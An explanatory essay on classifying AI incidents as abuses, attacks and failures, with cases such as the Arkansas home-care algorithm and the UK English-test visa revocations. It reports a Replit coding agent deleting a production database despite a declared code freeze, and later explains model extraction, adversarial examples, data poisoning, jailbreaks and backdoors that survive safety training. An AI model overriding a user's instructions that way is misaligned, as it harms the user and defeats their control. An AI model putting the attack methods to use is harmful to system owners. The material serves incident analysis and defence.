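# AI incidents as abuses, attacks and failures, and how the three classes overlap

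## What counts as an AI incident, and where the three classes come from

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm. *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a 2023 O'Reilly book chapter for practitioners by Patrick Hall, James Curtis and Parul Pandey, gives these examples: a security robot falls down the stairs of a shopping mall, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and health software steers care away from the patients who need it most. The chapter sorts such events roughly into three classes. In an abuse, someone uses AI to do harm. In an attack, someone acts against an AI system. In a failure, the harm comes from the system or from the way an organisation deployed it, and can occur without ill will from anyone. Many real incidents fall into more than one class.

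Computer security already had a concept of an incident, and a profession that responds to incidents. In *What to Do When AI Fails* (O'Reilly, 2020), lawyer Andrew Burt and data scientist Patrick Hall argued that this concept did not fit AI. They wrote that an incident in ordinary software generally requires some form of attacker, but an AI model can do harm while working as its engineers built it. For example, if a classifier that looks for malignant tumours in medical images starts to miss them, patients go undiagnosed even though nobody has broken in.

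Burt and Hall gave three reasons why AI is more prone to this. First, models decay as the world changes and no longer matches the data they learned from, so accuracy falls even when engineers maintain the code perfectly. The article came out early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when historical data had abruptly stopped resembling the present. Second, AI systems are more complex than most software, so it can be nearly impossible to work out what went wrong. Third, they are statistical, so some wrong results from a predictive model are a normal part of its operation, whereas a wrong result from a conventional program is often a bug. Burt and Hall acknowledged that other large software systems may share these traits to a lesser degree.

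They therefore defined an AI incident as any behaviour by the model that could cause harm, "expected or not". This definition is very broad, and they acknowledged that an unmonitored system is practically certain to have incidents under it. They accepted the breadth because they thought no organisation could prevent every incident, so each would have to decide which ones deserved a response.

### Harm, near harm and hazard

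Later definitions are narrower, and they disagree about near misses. The disagreement goes back to a term borrowed from aviation. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, edited collection of reported cases modeled partly on aviation's safety records. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is a case that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. McGregor used the single term "AI incident" for both real-world harm that AI systems had caused and harm that they had "very nearly caused".

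*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The harm need only be alleged because the database's editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether every claim is true. Under their but-for test, a system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For example, if a company's AI training programme leaks employee data through ordinary faulty access controls, the database excludes the leak because no AI component caused it.

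An event counts as near harm if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm when a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The guide puts hazards and weaknesses that have not yet led to any such event in a separate category called issues.

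The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "AI incident" for actual harm, whether it follows directly or indirectly from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. They list four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including mental health
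- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category. The OECD's "incident" is thus close to what aviation calls an accident, and its "hazard" includes what aviation calls an incident. The OECD still uses these definitions in its tracker of news reports. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify each news event as an incident, a hazard or neither.

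Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice, and a bank employee steps in when the victim is about to send money. Under the AIID guide, this is near harm and therefore an incident, provided that sources document the chain of events and the intervention. The OECD would call it a hazard if the fraud did no other harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same split across the field in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Policymakers' definitions, including the European Union's definition of a "serious incident", mostly require harm to have occurred, while those of some independent repositories do not. They list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the unsettled questions.

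The choice of definition affects how large each class looks. Security researchers often demonstrate an attack without harming anyone. By default, the AIID guide does not count such a demonstration as an incident, and it classifies a paper about a theoretical weakness as an issue. Under Burt and Hall's definition, the model's behaviour in the same demonstration could well count if the attack succeeds, since that behaviour has the potential for harm.

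### From two classes to three

The AIID and OECD definitions cover both intended and unintended harm. Perset and Aranda state that "use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse. Sorting incidents by intent was separate work that began with the technical faults of models.

In the two years to 2019, researchers wrote more than 200 papers on how adversaries could make machine learning fail. Others had catalogued accidental failures, but in separate schemes. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, put both kinds in one list. The paper calls a failure intentional when an active adversary tries to make the system misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". For example, a robot rewarded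 only for moving a box across a room does what its designers specified even if it knocks over a vase on the way.

The list has eleven intentional modes and six unintentional ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues labelled each intentional mode by what it compromises, using the three things that computer security traditionally protects: confidentiality (only authorised parties can see the data and the model), integrity (only they can change the system) and availability (they can reach it when they need it). They gave all six unintentional modes a different label, the safety of the system.

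"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" was written to give developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, because developers and lawyers kept describing machine learning failures as familiar software attacks such as data theft. Those descriptions are often misleading, since in seven of the paper's eleven intentional failure modes the attacker breaks no access rule in the traditional sense. For example, someone can copy a model by sending it carefully chosen queries through the same channel as any paying customer and building a replica from the answers.

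The 2019 scheme has no proper category for someone who uses a working AI system to harm others. The nearest entry is "reprogramming", in which an adversary gets a system to do a task its makers never intended. In the example given, a spammer opens accounts by using a photo classifier to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but Siva Kumar and colleagues treat this as something done to the classifier.

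In 2020 Burt and Hall made a similar distinction, but they were classifying events that an organisation has to respond to, whereas the Microsoft and Harvard group had classified ways for a model to go wrong. Burt and Hall's diagram divides AI incidents into malicious attacks and failures, and it attributes failures to accidents, negligence or unforeseeable external circumstances. This narrowed "failure" to cases without an adversary. Including negligence is important because it means that a failure can still be somebody's fault.

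The 2023 chapter adapts the same diagram and adds abuses. Hall, Curtis and Pandey describe these as nefarious uses of AI other than hacks and attacks on other AI systems. They mention hackers who use AI to strengthen their ordinary attacks and, as future possibilities, autonomous drone attacks and ethnic profiling by authoritarian governments. The chapter keeps the three security headings for attacks. Failures tend to involve algorithmic discrimination (when an automated system treats a group of people worse without justification), lapses in safety or performance, privacy violations, too little transparency, or problems with outside suppliers' components.

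They allowed for overlap between the classes. They wrote that incidents have multiple causes and tend to combine computer security with data privacy and discrimination. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users poisoned with racist messages. Discrimination also appears in their lists of both typical failures and availability attacks, in which an adversary induces a system to deny service to certain groups. An incident therefore can't be classified just by knowing that it ended in discrimination.

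### Two questions for sorting an incident

Hall, Curtis and Pandey explain the classes largely through examples. To classify an incident, it helps to ask whether there is an adversary, meaning a party who intends the harm or intends to subvert the AI system, and whether the system is the tool, the target or the source of the harm.

In criminology, *Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021) makes a similar distinction between crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The first two correspond closely to abuses and attacks. The third matches failures less well, because most failures are not crimes.

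The developer of an AI system builds it, the deployer puts it into use, and the user interacts with it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own language model for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. The AIID uses "deployer" more loosely, for anyone who operated or intentionally used the system during the event, so its records can list an attacker as a deployer.

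Now suppose that a bank deploys a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The table runs this invented chatbot through each class.

| Class | Is there an adversary? | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Yes | Tool | A fraudster asks the chatbot to write a polite payment reminder, adds a false account number and sends it to the bank's customers. |
| Attack | Yes | Target | A stranger types instructions that make the chatbot reveal another customer's balance. |
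| Failure | None needed | Source | The chatbot gives a customer the wrong date for a loan payment, and the customer has to pay a penalty. |

In the abuse, the chatbot breaks none of its rules. A bank's chatbot can reasonably write a payment reminder, and the harm comes from what the fraudster does with the text. The stranger in the second row, by contrast, has to make the chatbot break its rules. If the fraudster also had to trick the chatbot past a safeguard to get the message, the chatbot would be both target and tool, and the incident would be both an attack and an abuse.

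### A finer version: six mechanisms of harm

The three classes are broad, and the failure class in particular covers varied incidents. Hoffmann, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed six "mechanisms" after studying more than 200 incidents from the AIID. Hoffmann traced each "chain of harm", the series of events between the deployment of a system and the harm, and looked for recurring patterns. Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents, because the original set was not random and the database had since grown by more than half. The first three mechanisms are intentional and the other three are unintentional.

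- Harm by design: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that generate fake nude images of real people. This is abuse, and the developer shares the user's intent.
- AI misuse: someone uses a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. This is also abuse, with the user as the adversary.
- Attacks on AI systems: a cyberattack makes the system act, or fail to act, in a way that does harm. This is the attack class under another name.
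- AI failures: the system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output. This is failure in the narrow sense.
- Failures of human oversight: a person who should catch the system's mistakes does not, or cannot overrule it. In the three-way scheme this is a failure.
- Integration harm: a system that works as intended does harm as a side effect of the setting in which someone deployed it. This too is a failure.

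Most of the gain comes from the last three, because they call for different remedies. Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts loan decisions and a clerk approves them without reading them. More testing might reduce the chatbot's errors, but the clerk would still approve the rest. Or suppose the chatbot answers every question correctly, so the bank closes its telephone line. Customers who cannot type would lose access to their accounts, and testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal the problem.

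The mapping is rougher for intentional harms. Harm by design includes military targeting systems, which armed forces may use lawfully, and "abuse" is an odd word for lawful use. Outsiders also often cannot tell harm by design from misuse, because they cannot see which model a system contains or what its developer built it for. The three-way scheme avoids this problem by putting both under abuse. Misuse and attack can also be hard to separate. Hoffmann classifies as misuse a case in which trolls reported TikTok posts en masse so that automated moderation would remove them. But the trolls did this by feeding the moderation system false signals, so the system was a target as well as a tool.

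Intent is hard to classify in both schemes. Hoffmann describes it as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This is a sensible default for someone working from press reports, but it will misclassify some cases of concealed intent as unintentional.

The AIID guide now offers editors three "lenses" (misuse, failure and security) that closely resemble the 2023 classes, and says that they are not mutually exclusive. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists six ways an AI system can be linked to an incident, and people reporting an incident may select several. Sidhu and colleagues consider differences between taxonomies less harmful than differences between definitions, because different taxonomies can answer different questions about the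 same event.

However, the OECD's list makes it hard to identify incidents that involve an adversary. One category combines overreliance, such as a doctor accepting a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool, with intentional misuse, where somebody means harm. No category covers attacks on the system itself. Someone reporting the stranger who extracted a customer's balance from the bank's chatbot could choose "direct cause" (a malfunction or an erroneous output), "intentional misuse", or "other" with an explanation.

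## Failures of AI systems when nobody means harm

In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, AI failure in the narrow sense was by far the most common of the six mechanisms, occurring in 89. The AIID depends on press coverage, so the sample can't give real-world rates, but it shows how much reported harm occurs without an adversary. Some of this harm starts in the model, and the rest comes from the people who should check the system or from where an organisation deploys it.

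### Expected errors and what they add up to

Some wrong results are normal for any predictive model, and at scale even a low error rate affects many people. If the bank's chatbot answers 99.5% of questions correctly and customers ask it 20,000 questions a day, it gives 100 wrong answers a day, or 36,500 a year.

When a system searches for something rare, most of the cases it flags can be false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100,000 people sit an exam and 1,000 of them cheat. A detector that catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest candidates will flag 950 cheats and 1,980 honest people. About two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent, although it is right about 98% of all candidates. If half of the candidates had cheated, the same detector would flag 47,500 cheats and 1,000 honest people. Only about 2% of its accusations would then be false, so an examiner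 cannot judge from the error rate alone how far to trust an accusation.

Errors also cluster in particular kinds of cases. Burt and Hall's O'Reilly article describes a tumour model that may perform well overall but consistently miss a rare, aggressive cancer. Average accuracy hides this pattern, and if the missed cases belong mostly to one group of people, the result can be discrimination. Burt and Hall borrow a measure from banking called materiality, which multiplies the probability of a model error by its impact. The tumour model's materiality is high if doctors rely on the model alone, and lower if they also use blood tests and a radiologist's review.

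### Model decay

A model's error rate can start low and rise as conditions change and the training data no longer reflects them, a problem called model decay. Suppose a bank trains a loan model on data from years when a missed card payment usually meant the borrower was in financial trouble. Then the government lets everyone postpone payments for six months. Reliable borrowers start to miss payments too, and the model rejects them. If it wrongly rejected 2% of 50,000 applicants a year before the change and 6% afterwards, the number of people harmed each year rises from 1,000 to 3,000, although the code has not changed. The bank may be slow to notice, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

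One remedy for decay is a system that keeps updating itself from new data. Burt and Hall warn that such a system can be riskier than the decay, and their example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from hostile users.

Small risks add up even in a system that doesn't decay. If the chance of a serious incident is 0.1% on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one is about 31% over a year and 67% over three years. If the system does decay, the daily chance also rises.

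### A supplier's mistake in Arkansas

An organisation can also acquire a fault in a component it buys, and the fault can last a long time if staff can't explain how the component reaches a result. This happened in an Arkansas programme that pays for aides to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing.

In 2016 Arkansas switched from having nurses decide how many hours of home care each person received to using an algorithm for about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into a category with a fixed number of hours. The algorithm was a flowchart that fits on about 20 printed pages, far simpler than a modern language model. Some people could lose dozens of hours a month because of a one-point difference on a single answer. One woman with cerebral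 palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts with Legal Aid of Arkansas, about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced reductions.

The errors came to light almost by accident, through a federal lawsuit that Legal Aid filed in 2016, arguing that the state had not properly told people about the change. During questioning, Legal Aid's lawyer asked the algorithm's designer to work out one plaintiff's category by hand from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore the plaintiff's hours. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes problems, and it had also miscoded cerebral palsy. According to Hoffmann, more than 19% of people had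 incorrect calculations, and despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until the lawsuit forced them to look.

People disagreed about what counted as an error. The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was its mistake, but the designer did not consider the diabetes omission an error because New York used the same version. He did find that the omission had left about 19% of beneficiaries worse off and that the other version suited Arkansas slightly better.

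The errors also can't explain all of the cuts. Nineteen per cent of 8,000 is about 1,500 people, and the cerebral palsy fault affected hundreds, well short of the 4,000 whose hours were cut. Many people probably lost hours because the algorithm worked as the state intended. The state had decided how many hours went with each category, and fixing the software would not have changed that decision.

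Both kinds of cut were hard to challenge because the algorithm was opaque. By the lawyer's count, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because, as the Associated Press reported, the state had given too little public notice before adopting it. The ruling was not based on the coding errors or the size of the cuts. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes a similar lawsuit in Nebraska over an algorithm and home-care cuts for people with developmental disabilities.

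### An AI agent that deleted a database

The Arkansas software produced a number that officials then acted on. An AI agent takes actions itself, through software tools and with permissions someone has given it, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees it.

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database, the one a live service relies on. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the event as a safety failure with real harm and no adversary. The agent had issued several consequential commands as part of a task the user had delegated to it, and it did not need approval for each one.

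The registry contains 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an adversary triggering it, and 87 of those caused real harm. Only five of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues stress that these figures reflect what people publish and can't be read as failure rates.

Kumar and colleagues then compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, each of which hides an attacker's instruction in data the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database during ordinary work. To cover such cases, testers would have to vary the workload, the agent's permissions and the state of the system, with no attacker present. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps in tests, but anyone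 can check this gap from InjecAgent's design.

### Failures of human oversight

Having a person approve what the system does is an obvious precaution, but that person may still fail to correct the system. Hoffmann's main example is a British case about cheating in English tests, which is more complicated than the usual account suggests.

Between 2011 and 2014, many people applying for UK visas proved their English with a test from ETS, an American non-profit. In February 2014 the BBC showed people sitting the speaking test in place of the candidates. ETS then used voice recognition software to look for voices that appeared under more than one name, and two trained listeners checked each match. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, revoked the visas of people whose tests ETS declared invalid.

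The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports in its *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that the software flagged 88% of tests worldwide, or 58,464 out of 66,471. Listeners confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the other 42%, where they had some doubt. After a further review of patterns at each test centre, ETS classed 58% of UK tests as invalid and 39% as "questionable", and cleared only 2,222 outright. Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of recordings and that the reviewers went along with it, but the 97% is the combined share of UK tests that ETS classed as invalid or questionable after these reviews.

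Hoffmann attributes the failure to automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both may have contributed, but the listeners rejected 42% of matches, so they were not simply deferring to the software. The problem was that a rejected match seldom cleared the candidate. ETS had never used voice recognition on this exam, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. Testing the process on recordings from candidates known to be honest would have shown how often it produced false accusations.

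Oversight was weakest at the Home Office. Five civil servants, none with expertise in the method, visited ETS in 2014 to learn about it and listen to a few recordings. For two years the ministry revoked visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. The National Audit Office also found warning signs that the ministry had not investigated. For example, 100 people with supposedly fraudulent speaking tests had scored below the level required for study, although a hired proxy would be expected to score higher.

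The number of innocent people who lost their visas is still disputed. An expert for the National Union of Students suggested in 2015 that the software could be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases and human checkers in up to 30%. In 2016, the Home Office's expert estimated that well under 1% of the accusations were false, where 1% would have meant about 350 people. This estimate started from a 2% error rate in a pilot with another ETS exam and assumed that the human checkers had removed most of the false matches. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the checkers performed.

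The number of real cheats also matters, as in the exam example above, and it was clearly large. Courts convicted 25 people involved in organised fraud, and 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers. The Upper Tribunal held in *DK and RK* (March 2022) that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to require an answer from the accused, and that nobody had shown the process to be generally inaccurate. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* treat the ruling as authoritative. The BBC's *The English test that ruined thousands of lives* (2022) raised new doubts about the evidence.

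The ruling is good evidence against the idea that most of the accusations were false, but it does not show that the Home Office checked them properly in 2014. The tribunal wrote that the government's evidence had developed from "a stumbling and insecure beginning". By March 2019, about 2,500 people who had taken the test had been forced to leave the UK and 7,200 had left voluntarily, though some may have gone for other reasons. People with suspect certificates won about 40% of their first appeals. The Home Office analysed only its first 385 defeats. The appellant had proved that they did not cheat in 17% of these cases, and the Home Office had failed to prove cheating in another 57%.

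Oversight can also fail when the overseer is alert and competent. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, calculates a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions. However, many states require prescribers to consult the tool, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann describes doctors who follow the scores for fear of losing their licences, which leaves some patients in pain without medicine they need. Drivers of partly automated cars can have too little time to intervene. US safety investigators found many crashes in which the system handed control back less than one second before impact.

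### Integration harm

In the cases so far, a better model or check would have prevented at least some of the harm. In integration harm, the system works as intended, and the damage comes from its effect on everything around it.

The Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 2016. According to a 2024 evaluation of the next six years that Hoffmann reports, the alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Officers set out later for 911 calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator, because officers checking alerts couldn't answer calls. If each dispatch took one patrol car half an hour, 35 car-hours a day would be unavailable for 911 calls.

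Gunshot alerts could delay the police response to 911 calls even if every alert came from a real gunshot. If many were false alarms, ordinary model error would cause part of the delay, and the case would belong under both headings. A more accurate detector would then help, but the police would still have to decide how many officers to divert from 911 calls.

Starbucks used software to match shifts to predicted customer numbers. This saved the company money, but workers got unpredictable hours at short notice and could not plan their income. Hoffmann counts this as unintentional because the company probably overlooked its staff's needs and did not set out to hurt them.

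De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure how often AI at work fails to suit the people who use it. They asked 202 workers what traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, such as whether it should be imaginative or practical. They then had a language model read news reports of workplace incidents from the AIID and judge whether the system had the opposite of the trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this test, 83% of the incidents stemmed from a mismatch. Workers typically wanted precise or insightful systems and got basic or simple ones.

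They also surveyed 197 developers and attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' preferences, which leaned towards speed and efficiency. The 83% does not measure integration harm, because a system too imprecise for its task may simply be making errors. It also depends on a language model's guess, based on press reports, about what would have happened otherwise. The developer survey is more direct evidence that some mismatches begin at the design stage.

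### Failure modes in 499 generative AI incidents

Most of the systems above classify, score or detect. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video, and it fails in other ways. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, manually coded 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC. They found 14 failure modes and grouped them by the stage at which the problem arises. One incident could have several modes, so the counts add up to more than 499.

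| Stage | Count | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to meet contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of common sense (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), too little openness about the model's limits (3) |
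| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Their term is wider than "failure" in the three-way scheme because it includes malicious use, which is abuse, and weakness against adversarial prompts, which usually matters because attackers exploit it. Most of the other modes need no adversary. In a hallucination, for example, a model presents a false statement as fact. Improper use means relying on AI for work that needs professional training without properly checking the result.

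The harms and victims differed by mode. Malicious use was the most frequent mode behind impersonation and other harms to people's autonomy, and behind political, psychological and financial harms. Many of these incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. Hallucination was linked to harms to civil liberties, and all but one of those incidents involved false information presented in court. Privacy harms were mostly linked to how developers had collected data. Hallucination was also the mode most often linked to harm to users, while people who did not use the system were harmed mainly by what users did with it.

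The court cases combine two failures. A chatbot invents a precedent, and a lawyer files it without looking it up. One Canadian lawyer said she had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Li and colleagues coded the court cases as both hallucination and improper use, and argued that neither failure alone would have caused the harm.

These links are correlations. Where reports did not establish whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome, so the data are better for showing which modes and harms occur together than for estimating how much damage each mode does.

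### Is "failure" too broad to guide prevention?

One objection to the failure class is that it gives little help with prevention. Unlike abuse and attack, failure is defined largely by the absence of an adversary, so the class includes both a miscoded diagnosis in Arkansas and a shortage of patrol cars in Chicago. A safety officer who learns only that an incident was a "failure" doesn't know whether to call an engineer, retrain the staff or withdraw the system.

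The sub-types are specific enough to act on, and Hoffmann names remedies for each. For model errors, these are testing, monitoring and a way for people to appeal a result to a human reviewer. For failures of oversight, Hoffmann recommends changes to the reviewer's job, including giving the reviewer time to react and the freedom to disagree. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before deployment, in which the organisation studies the setting and consults the people the system will affect.

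The cases mostly support this. In Arkansas, calculating a few assessments by hand would probably have exposed the faults before anyone lost care, since a single hand calculation exposed them in court. The same kind of test in Chicago might have confirmed that the microphones worked but revealed nothing about 911 calls. The English-test case fits less well, because preventing that failure required both a measured error rate and officials who would act on warning signs.

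Some of the remedies are also unproven. Hoffmann reports that explanations of an AI system's output, which should help reviewers spot mistakes, have sometimes made reviewers' biases worse. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, but those who know more can distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

The objection is partly right, because the sub-types, rather than the broad class, guide prevention. The broad class has a more modest use: it keeps an organisation from treating safety as only a matter of keeping attackers out. Better security would not have restored anyone's care in Arkansas, and the Replit agent already had permission to delete the database.

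## Attacks on AI systems

An attack can damage an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that computer security protects.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, start from the same properties and add a fourth aim. Their work is the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists these attacker objectives:

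- Availability breakdown: disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- Integrity violation: making the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: obtaining restricted information, such as training data, details of the model or documents the system can consult. This is NIST's name for a loss of confidentiality, and it covers company secrets as well as personal data.
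- Misuse enablement: getting around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

Misuse enablement applies to generative AI. Developers now train models to refuse harmful requests, which gives attackers a new safeguard to defeat. They can try a jailbreak or, if they can alter the model, train it further until it stops refusing. NIST's earlier edition called this objective "abuse", which the trade publication SC Media explained as using AI tools for malicious ends such as writing phishing emails. The new name fits the three classes better because it covers only the attack on the safeguard, not any abuse that follows.

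An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can access. Many can only send inputs and see the outputs, which NIST calls query access. Others can tamper with the training data, the model, its source code, or the web pages and documents the model will later process.

### Confidentiality

Suppose a bank screens payments with a very simple model. It uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how unusual the amount is for the customer (x₁) and how well established the recipient is (x₂). The model calculates

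score = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and blocks the payment if the score is above zero. An outsider who can submit any values and see the exact score can copy this model with three queries. The input (0, 0) returns −0.5, which is the constant. The input (1, 0) returns 2.5, so the first weight is 3, and (0, 1) returns −2.5, so the second is −2. Nothing inside the bank's model has changed, but the model is no longer secret. This is model extraction.

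Real models are much harder to copy, since they can have billions of weights and may return only a decision. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even building a functionally equivalent copy can take too much computation to be practical. An approximate copy may still be good enough to sell or to help plan another attack. Owners can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both. Queries can also expose training data, through membership inference or by making a model repeat text it has memorised.

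Much of what is worth stealing from an AI system is in customers' prompts, outside the model itself. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to such companies, dropped all three.

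According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web address and login credentials that would reveal any use. Third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence of break-ins, hosting companies looking at prompts without authorisation, and careless data handling, so outside attackers do not account for all of the leakage.

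NIST's taxonomy treats break-ins at hosting companies as ordinary cybersecurity problems because they don't exploit anything specific to machine learning. That distinction is reasonable for a technical taxonomy, but it matters less for classifying incidents, since the customers of a hosted AI system have lost their secrets whether or not the attack exploited machine learning.

### Integrity: adversarial examples

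An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gives a different output. Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and δ for the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than ε.

The bound ε keeps the change small. One common way to measure size is to take the largest change to any single feature.

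The bank's model gives a fraudulent payment with features (0.60, 0.55) a score of 1.80 − 1.10 − 0.50 = 0.20, so it blocks the payment. With ε = 0.05, the fraudster can make the amount slightly more ordinary and pick a slightly better established recipient, which changes the features to (0.55, 0.60). The score falls to 1.65 − 1.20 − 0.50 = −0.05, and the payment goes through.

The direction of the change matters. Lowering both features by 0.05 gives a score of 0.15, and the model still blocks the payment. A fraudster who has extracted the weights knows which way to move each feature, which is one reason extraction is often a step towards another attack.

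In a linear model like this one, an attacker can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. If each had a weight of only 0.01, the sum would be 1,500, and changing every number by 0.001, which is too little to see, could move the score by 1.5. Neural networks are not linear, but they are vulnerable too. Vassilev and colleagues mention the possible explanation that these models rely on patterns that predict the right label but do not match what people see.

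Attackers can craft adversarial examples without knowing a model's weights. Recent methods can find one using only the model's answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model and craft the example against it, because examples that fool one model often fool another.

Researchers have used stickers to fool a road sign classifier and printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. Fraudsters have mostly used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, which state agencies used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples.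 The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research. The formal definition is useful for testing a model against the worst case, but it describes few of the attacks that criminals have carried out.

### Integrity: poisoned data and injected instructions

Data poisoning changes what a model learns. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a suspicion score and blocks everything above 0.5, the midpoint between the average for legitimate mail (0.2) and the average for spam (0.8). If the filter has learned from 100 legitimate messages and a spammer gets 25 messages scoring 0.8 into that group, the legitimate average rises to 0.32 and the cut-off to 0.56, so spam that scores 0.53 now gets through.

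Around the time of the attack on Tay, spammers also tried to shift Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. Attackers also submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that shares information about malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal's classifier all kept learning from new data after release, so attackers could try to manipulate them by supplying some of that data.

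A model that is trained only once can still be poisoned if its data comes from the open web. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a particular word or pattern appears in the input. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive later safety training.

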